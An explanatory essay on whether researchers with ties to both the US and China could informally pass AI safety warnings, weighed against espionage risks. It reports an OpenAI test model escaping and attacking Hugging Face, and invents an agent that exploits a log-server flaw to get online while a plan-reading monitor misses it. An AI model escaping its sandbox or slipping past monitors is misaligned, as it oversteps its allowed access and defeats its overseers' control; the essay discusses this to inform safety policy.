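# Researchers with ties to both the United States and China as informal channels for AI safety warnings

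## Who these researchers are and what a safety warning would contain

Most of the world's leading AI labs, the companies and institutes that train advanced AI models, are American or Chinese. The two countries compete over the technology and guard it as a matter of national security, yet many of the researchers who build it know one another. They studied in the same departments, wrote papers together or worked for the same companies, and they still meet at conferences. A researcher with ties to both countries is someone with working or personal relationships in both countries' AI communities.

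Such ties matter for safety because a failure in one lab's models can recur in another's. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Any lab with models of similar ability could have the same accident, and would presumably want to hear about it early. A safety warning is a message that an AI system has done, or could do, serious harm, or that a safeguard has failed.

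### Three groups of researchers

The first group consists of Chinese-born researchers at American labs. Many came to the United States for graduate study and then took jobs there. In *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, Metz and Tan reported for The New York Times that researchers who grew up and studied in China have for years held major roles at the leading American labs. At Meta, they wrote, colleagues joke to new hires in the AI division that they should know both Mandarin and Hack, the company's own programming language. Working at an American lab can be uncomfortable for these researchers. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, and explained the decision in a blog post.

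The second group is returnees, who studied or worked abroad and then moved back to a Chinese company or university. The best known, Yang Zhilin, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, after internships at Google and Meta, and went home to found Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) quotes Yang's supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, who recalled that Yang left because not trying to start a company would always have been a regret. Another returnee, also named Yao Shunyu but unrelated to the first, left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Returnees often go back for personal reasons, which involve no quarrel with the colleagues who stay. One researcher, who had been at the Massachusetts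 Institute of Technology and then joined the Chinese developer Zhipu, said on a podcast that he went back because of his wife, according to *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The third group is academics with collaborators in both countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that some of those papers are about AI safety. The groups overlap, since a returnee may keep publishing with a former supervisor in America. In WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, a spokesperson for NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, says that collaborations between students and advisers often last long after the student has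 left.

A researcher has a tie to the other country if someone there would answer their message. Ancestry alone is not enough, and many Chinese-American researchers have no professional contacts in China. A professor with no Chinese family has a tie if they once supervised the head of a Beijing company.

That message would travel by an informal channel, meaning one between people who are not acting for a government or employer when they share information. Examples include a text to an old classmate or a conversation over dinner at a conference. The term excludes organised talks, even between the same two people, such as Track 2 dialogues, where experts from two countries meet by arrangement without speaking for their governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) mentions one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together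 scientists from both countries. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up their own communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

### Four kinds of message

American labs have already had to decide what safety information to give competitors. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share it with one another. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers: flaws that let people get round a model's safeguards, attempts by outsiders to break into or tamper with models, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The six firms that first took part, none of them Chinese, are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

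For a warning between friends, it helps to sort the contents a little differently, into four kinds.

The simplest warning reports an incident, in which a system did something harmful or escaped control. A warning may instead report that a test found a dangerous capability that has not yet harmed anyone. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that makes the same distinction. Its entry *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) classed the Claude model's discovery of weaknesses in certain cryptographic algorithms as a hazard, because the discovery could plausibly lead to an incident but had not broken anything in use. A warning may also report the failure of a safeguard, such as a filter, a monitoring program or the sealed environment in which a lab runs its tests. It may include the technical method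 behind any of these, such as how the tester brought out the dangerous behaviour or how the model got past the safeguard.

The method is the sensitive part of a warning. To find out the worst a model can do, testers use elicitation techniques, which draw out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which raised its scores on many tasks and which some developers now build into their products. Because the same technique can help both to test a model and to improve it, a tester who explains exactly how they found a dangerous ability may also show a competitor how to make its own model perform better.

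Findings and methods are hard to separate, though. The Forum's members have shared whole collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, and a jailbreak is a method. They can do so because their agreement limits recipients to safety and security uses, but two friends on a messaging app have no such agreement. Even if a warning leaves out the method, a rival who hears that a model can do something learns that it is possible.

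### Five steps a warning must pass

For a warning to do any good, a researcher with ties to both countries must know of the danger and feel free to tell others about it. The warning must then reach a suitable person who believes it and can act on it.

Even people close to an incident may not know enough to give a full warning. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, but OpenAI did not reveal its part until July 21. Between those dates, even Hugging Face's own staff could have told others only that something had attacked them, not what it was or why it did so.

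The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that information sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value once people fear a regulator's penalty, a lost competitive advantage or a lawsuit. The Forum's members are companies with lawyers and a signed agreement, while an employee acting alone has neither and can also lose a job or a visa.

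The same brief is relevant to the third and fifth steps. Information may not reach the people who most need it because nobody has the job of receiving it, and an organisation that can receive a report may still lack the staff and procedures to act on it. Both problems are worse when the warning goes to a friend, because people choose friends for reasons unrelated to whether they work on a rival's safety team.

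Whether a recipient believes a warning depends as much on how they interpret it as on the sender's honesty. After OpenAI's disclosure, headlines described an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he said that the agent had done what it was asked and that "its way out of it was to cheat". Two experts with the same public facts could reach quite different levels of alarm, and a classmate reading a three-line message on a phone has much less information than they do.

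A warning must pass every step, so its overall chance of having any effect is the product of the chances at each step. If each step had a four-in-five chance, to use made-up numbers, about one warning in three would have any effect. If each step had an even chance, about three in a hundred would. Having many people with ties makes it more likely that at least one warning succeeds. If twenty of them each had that three-in-a-hundred chance and acted independently, at least one would succeed nearly half the time. But they would not act independently, because one new company rule or one arrest in the news could silence all twenty.

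### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a tester at an American lab gives a new agent a programming task inside a sealed environment with no internet connection. The agent needs a piece of software that is missing, so it exploits a flaw in the server that collects its logs to get online and download the software. A monitoring program that reads the agent's written plans should have raised an alarm but didn't. During her doctorate, the tester shared an office with a man who now works at a Chinese lab, and they still write to each other every few weeks.

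| Kind of message | What she would tell him | What he could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An incident happened | One of our agents got out of its test environment on Tuesday. We stopped it within an hour. | Search his own lab's logs for odd network traffic, and put off tests that would run overnight with nobody watching. He has little idea what to look for. |
| A test found a dangerous capability | Our new model can find an unknown flaw in server software and use it to get online. It did so in 6 runs out of 40. | Test his lab's model for the same ability before release. He also learns how good the American model is. |
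| A safeguard failed | Our monitor missed it. It reads the agent's written plan, and the plan never mentioned the flaw. | Check whether his lab's monitor has the same blind spot, and take the test machines off the network. He also learns of a hole in her lab's defences. |
| The technical method | The instructions and tools she gave the agent, and the code it wrote to get out. | Reproduce the escape and prove that a repair works. He could also use the tools to make his own agents better hackers, or turn the code on someone else. |

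The third message seems to offer the best tradeoff. He learns where to look and can write his own test without seeing hers. The fourth adds certainty about the repair but has much greater drawbacks. If both labs run the same server software, though, nobody can fix the flaw without its details, and those should go to the programmers who maintain the software, not to her classmate.

Suppose she sends the third message. She knows what happened because she read the logs herself, and she has decided to take the risk of telling him. But he prepares training data and has never run an agent test, so he has to take the news to the manager who does, and explain where he got it. He trusts her after five years in the same office, but the manager has never met her and may well wonder whether an American competitor wants to delay a Chinese release by a month. The friendship gets the message to China but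 is not much help in persuading the manager, who is the person who can act on it. If the classmate had run the agent tests himself, the same message might have changed something that afternoon.

If the tester instead worked at the Chinese lab and the old office-mate at the American one, the four messages would read the same and the manager would be about as suspicious, but two things would change.

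Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the files that anyone can download to run the model. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If her lab plans to publish this model, a warning beforehand concerns Americans directly, because some of them will be running it within days of its release. After publication, the method reveals less about her lab, since outsiders can study the model themselves, but anyone who has the method can use it on every copy.

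The other change is that the American lab receiving the warning can readily alert five more firms if it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an option the classmate in Beijing could not count on. But the lab might not trust the source. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models by harvesting the answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A tip from an employee of one of those competitors would therefore go to people whose job is to be suspicious of it.

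There are three views of such ties. One is that they are a useful route for warnings, because friends will tell each other early and frankly what their employers would hold back. Another is that they are mainly a route for stolen technology, because researchers who trust each other enough to share a warning could just as easily share the technical method, which is worth more money. The third is that warnings should go through governments and organised dialogues, which can check a message, get it to someone with the power to act and spare any one researcher the risk of sending it.

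## The case that personal ties can carry warnings

One argument for relying on friends is that official warnings move slowly. Before a company tells a foreign competitor about a failure, it has to establish what happened, get managers and lawyers to agree on how much to admit, and work out whom to tell. Everyone involved has reasons to wait. A tester with a former office-mate at the other lab can write to him the same evening.

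A researcher can also write to a friend at another lab before she is sure there is a problem. A company will want proof first, because a false alarm would embarrass it. She risks very little by asking a friend, "This is probably nothing, but have your agents ever done this?", and he can simply answer no. Sometimes the proof only comes from asking. A lab that finds a strange log will probably blame a bug, but if it learns that another lab has found the same thing, both have a reason to investigate.

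A warning from a friend is also easier to understand and believe. Two people who trained in the same department use the same technical words for the same things, and many researchers with ties to both countries speak both languages, so they need no translator. After years of working together, the person receiving a warning knows whether the sender exaggerates, and the sender knows whether the recipient can keep a confidence. Two institutions that have never dealt with each other would struggle to learn as much in the week after an accident.

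For this argument to work, a friend's message only has to arrive before the government's some of the time, or arrive when no official message is coming.

### Who makes this argument about AI

Yaqi Li comes close to making this case in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay on why researchers in the two countries kept working together after their governments had stopped cooperating on AI policy. Li points to people who spent time at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and now work at Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation concerned with AI safety. Li argues that if any single channel between the countries closed, these relationships "would sustain cooperation through alternative pathways". But the cooperation Li describes is joint research and a shared vocabulary, and Li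 does not claim that the relationships would carry news of an accident. The people in Li's examples also work mostly on policy, so they would seldom be the first to see a test go wrong.

Other writers say only that the two research communities are closely connected. Caixin Global's *China, US Remain Bound in AI Race Despite Trade Tensions, Insiders Say* (2025) reports that speakers at a Lisbon technology conference said open-source models, business incentives and the exchange of talent tie the two countries together. The analyst Matt Sheehan told Metz and Tan that the benefits of hiring and collaborating with Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage, but he was referring to benefits to American research. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review calls for organised talks, in the form of many more unofficial meetings of experts, so that each side can learn what the other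 fears.

There is decent evidence that these ties exist. WIRED counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the 2025 NeurIPS conference (2.7%), compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) the year before. PulseAugur's *US and China AI researchers maintain deep ties despite competition*, an AI-written summary of an article by Viola Zhou in Rest of World, describes shared alumni networks and researchers who swap papers over WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. A Wall Street Journal article in the Greek newspaper To Vima describes one such network around a professor named Tang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Former students of his went to top Silicon Valley companies, and he also has ties to two of the main Chinese developers. He developed algorithms at Tsinghua with Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, and he turned part of the lab there into the company now known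 as Z.ai.

A warning would also reach Chinese readers who already know the subject. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on the dangers of advanced AI, and found that 85% reported the essays neutrally. An engineer in Beijing who hears from a friend that an AI agent escaped its test has probably come across the idea before. But Duff also found that a popular WeChat account summarised an essay by Anthropic's chief executive the day after it came out, so anything a lab publishes will reach China quickly without friends' help. Friends matter for passing on what a lab does not publish, and they may also pass on what Chinese editors leave out. Only 43% of the articles and posts mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays.

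### Weak ties

*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) presents a sociological theory about which relationships carry news from one group to another. It defines the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. Close friends tend to know the same people. If Ann is close to both Bo and Chen, they will probably meet through her and get on. Granovetter exaggerated this tendency into a rule that whenever one person has strong ties to two others, those two have at least a weak tie to each other.

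The rule implies that, in practice, bridges are weak ties. A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two people. Suppose Ann has two close friends, Bo and Chen. By the rule, Bo and Chen know each other, so news can travel from Ann to Bo through Chen, and Ann's tie to Bo is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has another close friend, which is rare. Losing an acquaintance can therefore cut a group off from more news than losing a close friend.

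Granovetter tested the idea on professionals in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had heard about their new job through a personal contact, 16.7% saw that contact at least twice a week, 55.6% less often but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. Many of these contacts were old college friends or former colleagues, much like the people who would carry a warning between American and Chinese labs. The result is weaker than it looks, because most people have far more acquaintances than close friends and would hear about more jobs from them even if each one were less useful. Granovetter raised this objection and could not rule it out.

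A second piece of evidence comes from a study across a social divide, in which researchers asked white Americans to get a booklet to a black stranger by passing it along a chain of people who knew one another. Half the chains reached their target when the first white sender to hand the booklet to a black recipient called that person an acquaintance, compared with 26% when the sender called that person a friend.

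Passing on a job lead is safe, though, whereas someone who sends a warning could lose their job. People may take that kind of risk only for someone they trust. *Bringing strong ties back in (1997)* used a 1988 survey in the Chinese city of Tianjin, where officials assigned jobs, and found that people got jobs through strong ties more often than through weak ones. Often, a go-between who was close to both the applicant and the official connected them. *Social capital and job search in urban China* later compared research methods using the job searches of 172 Chinese graduates. It concluded that the usual method overstates how much strong ties help people get well-paid jobs and understates the value of weak ties. These studies don't settle whether a risky message has to go through a close friend.

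Migration may create exceptions to Granovetter's rule that strong ties are rarely bridges between groups. The rule works because close friends spend time in the same places and so meet the same people. When a researcher moves back from Pittsburgh to Beijing, she and a friend who stays behind keep the trust they built working together, but each now meets people the other doesn't. Their tie can be both strong and close to being a bridge.

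Granovetter also thought that people trust a leader largely because someone they know can vouch for him. In the same way, if a tester writes to a classmate at a Chinese lab, the classmate can vouch for the tester to his manager, because he knows the tester directly. By the fifth retelling, the manager is hearing a rumour from someone who doesn't know the source and can't vouch for him.

### Epistemic communities

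A warning also needs a listener who sees why it matters, such as a member of what political scientists call an epistemic community. Haas (1992) defined this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical policy aim. Governments turn to such experts when they face a problem they do not understand, often after a shock. If experts in two countries hold the same beliefs, they will give their governments similar advice, and the two governments' policies may converge.

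A warning can be short when the sender and recipient share beliefs about what causes problems. For example, "Our monitor only reads the agent's plan" will alarm someone who already thinks a plan may leave out what the agent is going to do, but anyone else will take it as a technical detail.

Haas held that epistemic communities can spread across borders through conferences, joint research and informal contacts. He distinguished them from professions such as economics, though the followers of one school of economics may form an epistemic community. AI researchers in general do not meet this standard, because many have the technical knowledge but do not share the concern about risk. A better candidate is the group of 88 people from 11 countries who, according to China Focus, signed a 2025 statement on research priorities in AI safety. Members of an epistemic community need not agree on everything,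 as Adler (1992) showed in *The emergence of cooperation*, which found that the American experts who developed nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground and the same opponents.

The theory has limits. Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states still strongly affects whether they follow expert advice. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists, usually in single case studies. That research is therefore not a reliable measure of how often such communities succeed.

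### Soviet and American scientists at Pugwash

Supporters of informal contact most often cite the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. These began in 1957, when leading scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries met to discuss nuclear weapons. The main study of their effect on Moscow, Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), uses Soviet archives to argue that networks of scientists and doctors helped bring about arms control.

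His best-known example is missile defence. American scientists had come to think that it would make both countries less safe, because each side would build more warheads to overwhelm the other's defences. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then face only the missiles that survived the attack. Some leading Soviet scientists doubted this argument, and the Americans worked to persuade them. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites.

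Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* re-examines Evangelista's evidence step by step. The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is strong. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans, two of whom credited the meetings with the change. The evidence that Soviet leaders then changed policy because of their scientists is much weaker. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders had already given up on missile defence as a technology and would have signed the treaty anyway.

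Participants made larger claims. In a 1972 report, the head of the Soviet group, Mikhail Millionshchikov, traced six agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, to Pugwash proposals (quoted in Evangelista, 2023, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). But Evangelista notes that Millionshchikov wrote the report to justify continued government support (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*), which gave him good reason to credit Pugwash generously.

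Historians take Evangelista's work seriously but don't consider the question settled. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, call his book the seminal work on Pugwash. They judge that the conferences arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly. But they find the effects hard to assess, because many documents remain secret and the conferences worked informally. Harsher critics have described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

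Pugwash supports only part of the case for personal ties. It was an organised dialogue, although much of the persuasion seems to have happened in the private meetings that grew up around it. It shows that scientists from rival countries can learn to trust one another and change one another's minds about a danger. But that took months or years, and both sides could discuss the policy openly. The gene-editing and coronavirus cases are closer to an urgent warning. The Soviet scientists also had access to their country's top leaders, and Evangelista's 2023 talk leaves open whether Chinese scientists have similar access. He also points out that contact between Americans and Chinese is far more common than contact with Soviet citizens ever was, so an arms-control scientist's contacts are less special. For warnings, having more contacts could be an advantage.

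### Fifty ties at once

Many personal ties together can be likely to carry a warning even if each one is unreliable. If each of the five steps has an even chance of success, the invented figure used earlier, one tie works one time in 32, or about 3% of the time. With 50 independent ties, the chance that all of them fail is 31/32 to the 50th power, or about 20%, so there is about an 80% chance that at least one works.

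The main objection, already raised, is that a single rule could silence everyone at once. If that happens nine times in ten, the 80% chance applies only one time in ten, and the overall chance falls to about 8%. Adding ties barely helps, because even an unlimited number could not lift the overall chance above 10%. More ties would help much more if each person separately had a nine-in-ten chance of staying silent.

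| Assumption | 1 tie | 50 ties | 500 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is silenced | 3% | 80% | almost 100% |
| Each person separately stays silent nine times in ten | 0.3% | 14% | 79% |
| One rule silences everyone nine times in ten | 0.3% | 8% | 10% |

Something like the case in the last row happened to Pugwash. In the early 1960s, Evangelista recounts in the 2019 forum, the US State Department barred the advisory board of the government's arms-control agency from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through the conferences. That single order covered a whole group of well-placed people. Such failures can also happen without a rule. If only three people at a lab know about an accident and none of them has a friend in China, other people's ties are useless.

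One reply is that a warning need not be complete or prompt to be useful. A rule that stops people from describing an accident may still let them hint at it by asking a question. If the rule silenced everyone only half the time when they just wanted to hint, 50 ties would succeed about 40% of the time instead of 8%. A hint also requires less trust, since the listener can check it independently. And if a ban or a scare keeps everyone quiet for a month, a late message still helps a lab that has not yet released its own model.

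Weeks after her agent escaped through its log server, the tester could ask her friend whether he had ever checked what his own log server can reach. He would then know which machine to test, though she would have told him nothing directly about the accident. A vaguer hint could do harm, because he might run the wrong test, find nothing and stop looking.

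## The case that personal ties mainly carry stolen technology

The tester asks a friend in Beijing whether he has checked his log server because she wants to prevent an accident. Her employer's security staff would see an employee discussing an unreleased model with a competitor, and would want to stop her from writing again.

Many people in Washington would side with the security staff. The FBI estimates that Chinese theft of intellectual property costs $225 billion to $600 billion a year, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The FBI also links China to roughly 60% of cases involving theft of trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. It says that 80% of prosecutions for economic espionage, the theft of trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, involve conduct that would help Beijing. These figures cover every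 industry, though, and prosecutions partly reflect where investigators choose to look.

In January 2026 the Justice Department won its first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, against a former Google engineer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, argued in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) that prosecutors should now pursue more such cases. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China's campaign of theft combines academic collaboration and investment with hacking and human spies (*China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, hearing transcript, 2026).

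The best-known version of the argument about AI labs is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that thousands of people at the labs knew the most important secrets, that the labs did almost no background checks and that researchers talked too freely at San Francisco parties. The essay proposed that labs vet, separate and closely monitor the few dozen people who need to know how each breakthrough works.

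The labs have since moved in that direction. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with nine in all of 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Some of the people Anthropic recruited from the intelligence agencies watch its own staff, and Meta keeps its main AI team in a building that other employees cannot enter, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

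Aschenbrenner also predicted that without better security the labs would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and it is hard to tell whether the prediction came true. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute writes that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones. He thinks independent work would be unlikely to produce such a steady gap and blames distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. But published research that everyone reads, or a lasting shortage of chips, could also keep the gap steady. None of these explanations depends on researchers leaking secrets through personal ties.

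### Safety knowledge that makes models stronger

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, examines how far safety knowledge overlaps with the knowledge needed to build better models. It discusses how Americans could help make Chinese AI safer without making it more capable, and describes three ways they might fail.

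Some safety techniques have other uses from the start. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that get higher ratings. RAND points out that the raters could reward support for freedom and equality or for Communist Party ideology. The same training also makes a model more useful to paying customers.

A developer can also turn a safety test into training material. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks consists of tasks and a way to score the results, which is most of what a developer needs to train a model to do those tasks better.

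Finally, safety research sometimes produces ideas that later improve models. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, mainly to check whether it is safe. In a few cases, their discoveries have inspired designs that need less computing power but are no safer. Such designs are especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit the chips they can buy.

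RAND sees less risk in non-technical subjects, such as how to manage risk, which abilities should count as "red lines" and how to run a safety institute. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a Georgetown University research centre, makes a similar distinction in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She wants labs to disclose the results of their safety tests and their reasons for thinking a model is safe enough, and says this information overlaps very little with their trade secrets, which concern how they build models.

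| Safety knowledge | Could it help a rival build a stronger model? |
|---|---|
| Training methods, such as learning from human feedback | Yes, directly. |
| Test tasks for dangerous abilities, with the scoring | Yes, as training material. |
| Discoveries about how models work inside | Sometimes, by suggesting a more efficient design. |
| Test results without the tasks | Not much, beyond showing what is possible. |
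| Red lines, risk management and reporting rules | Hardly at all. |

RAND's lower-risk list includes incident reporting, meaning the rules for who must report what. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and RAND thought Americans could learn from China's experience. An actual accident report may contain technical details. The tester's message about her monitor does, but those details would not help anyone train a better model, so they are a poor reason to withhold it. The difficulty is that her friend will probably first ask how she found the blind spot.

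RAND also worries about safety help that gives away no secrets. Better seatbelts and brakes may encourage people to drive faster, and making AI more reliable may encourage China to use it in weapons or critical infrastructure before it is reliable enough. American officials had a similar worry about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They shared the technology with the Soviet Union but withheld it from Pakistan, partly because they feared that Pakistan would respond by keeping its weapons closer to launch. This objection applies better to a finished safety technique than to a warning, because someone who hears that a monitor doesn't work has a reason to slow down.

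China's researchers may be good enough to discover most of these things themselves. RAND accepts that there is some truth in this, but answers that a lead of "even just months" could matter, especially if progress at the leading labs becomes much faster. That is a reasonable answer about training methods, but for warnings the same delay is a reason to share. If a Chinese lab would need six months to discover the blind spot in its own monitor, it will spend those months running agents that the monitor can't properly watch, and faster progress would make that more dangerous.

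RAND recommends that Americans build relationships with Chinese experts now, on carefully chosen subjects. It found that earlier contact between specialists helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on the nuclear locks, and that a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

### Pressure through family, money and careers

A researcher loyal to their employer may still give in to pressure. John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, said at the hearing that the Chinese authorities exploit people's relatives in China, business interests and immigration worries to make them pass on information. Two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, wrote to nine AI companies in April 2026 about Chinese state programmes that reward researchers abroad with salaries, research funds and lab space for sending their knowledge to China. Banks published the letter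 in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

Mahmood adds a legal argument. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. Mahmood concludes that these researchers have "little choice but to comply". That conclusion is too strong, because the 38% figure measures where people studied, not their citizenship. The law is also hard to enforce against someone in California who has no family or property in China and no plans to return, though China can put much more pressure on someone whose parents live in Shanghai.

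Chinese officials can also pressure the friend who receives the warning. The tester may have no relatives in China, but her old office-mate lives there, and officials who learn of her message could make him hand it over and ask her for more. She might never know that the later questions came from them.

### Why an employer would forbid warnings too

Toner says that the secrets of model design often amount to a few sentences, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently carry them to new employers in their heads. A company can notice an employee downloading thousands of files, but it can't easily tell whether a single sentence, especially one sent in an encrypted chat, describes a safety monitor or a training method.

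Sharing a warning also looks suspicious. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that signs of an espionage approach include persistent questions about sensitive work and encouragement to keep secrets. Two friends discussing a failed safeguard would probably do both. O'Neill also listed a relationship that develops unusually quickly, but that sign would not apply to people who have known each other since graduate school.

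The employer has to set a rule before it knows what staff will say. If it allows such messages, it bears the loss when a secret gets out, while most of the benefit of a good warning goes to a competitor and the public. It may therefore forbid them all, even if it thinks most would be harmless. It could ask staff to get each message approved, but warnings would then have to wait for the managers and lawyers the informal channel was supposed to avoid. A list of facts that staff may share without asking, such as test results, would be quicker, but the employer would still have to trust them not to share anything else.

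Aschenbrenner's essay defends such secrecy as realistic by pointing to trading firms. People at those firms said an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out their advantage, yet the firms manage to keep their secrets.

### False and planted warnings

A competitor could invent a warning to make a lab delay a release. It could also use one to get information, since a lab that explains why it doesn't have the problem may reveal how its safeguards work.

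Impostors already use the names of people in the AI field. The security company Proofpoint found that hackers it linked to China had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an analyst at an American think tank, asking for comments on the military use of Claude. From July 2026 they posed as two former US officials, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). They wanted the passwords to experts' email accounts. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. Separately, OpenAI reported that operators working for Beijing had covertly promoted narratives to manipulate a genuine debate about American AI policy, according to *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (FDD, 2026). Neither case involved sending a researcher a fake accident report, but the same methods would work for that.

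An old friendship offers some protection against false warnings, because the recipient knows how the sender writes and can call her to check. It helps less if a hacker is writing from her real account or if she believes a false story that someone else told her. A claim that the recipient can test is better protection. If the sender asks him to check what his log server can reach, a lie wastes an afternoon of his time. If she tells him that models like his have begun to deceive their testers, he might need weeks to find out whether it is true, and a planted message of that kind could delay a release by just as long.

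### Theft that needs no insider

China has ways to get American technology that don't depend on personal ties. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in which three Chinese companies, using about 24,000 accounts, had tried to distil its models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a warning about distillation in September 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from Gladstone AI, describes a demonstration its investigators watched, in which hackers worked out the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone.

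Even the House Select Committee on the CCP gave insiders little attention in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, its April 2026 report on how China builds up its AI industry. The report's eight findings concern chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing, distillation and weak enforcement, and none is about researchers passing on secrets.

The security side replies that insiders are still the worst threat. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology-policy institute, calls them the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage, though it is describing American industry as a whole. Mahmood argues that insiders and hackers make each other more effective, because an insider can tell hackers where to look and help hide the evidence. Toner notes that distillation cannot copy a whole model, so a rival would still want to know how the original was made.

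These are good reasons to worry about employees with access to secrets, but much weaker reasons to worry about employees with friends in China. An insider can copy files for money without knowing anyone at a Chinese lab, and an intelligence service can recruit a stranger. In autumn 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a listening device in a conference room. Prosecutors said the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, which screening for ties to China would not have revealed.

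### Talent and suspicion

Matt Sheehan thinks Chinese talent is worth the espionage risk, partly because so many researchers stay. Metz and Tan report that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American universities or companies in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Toner told Metz and Tan that losing this flow of talent would threaten the American lead.

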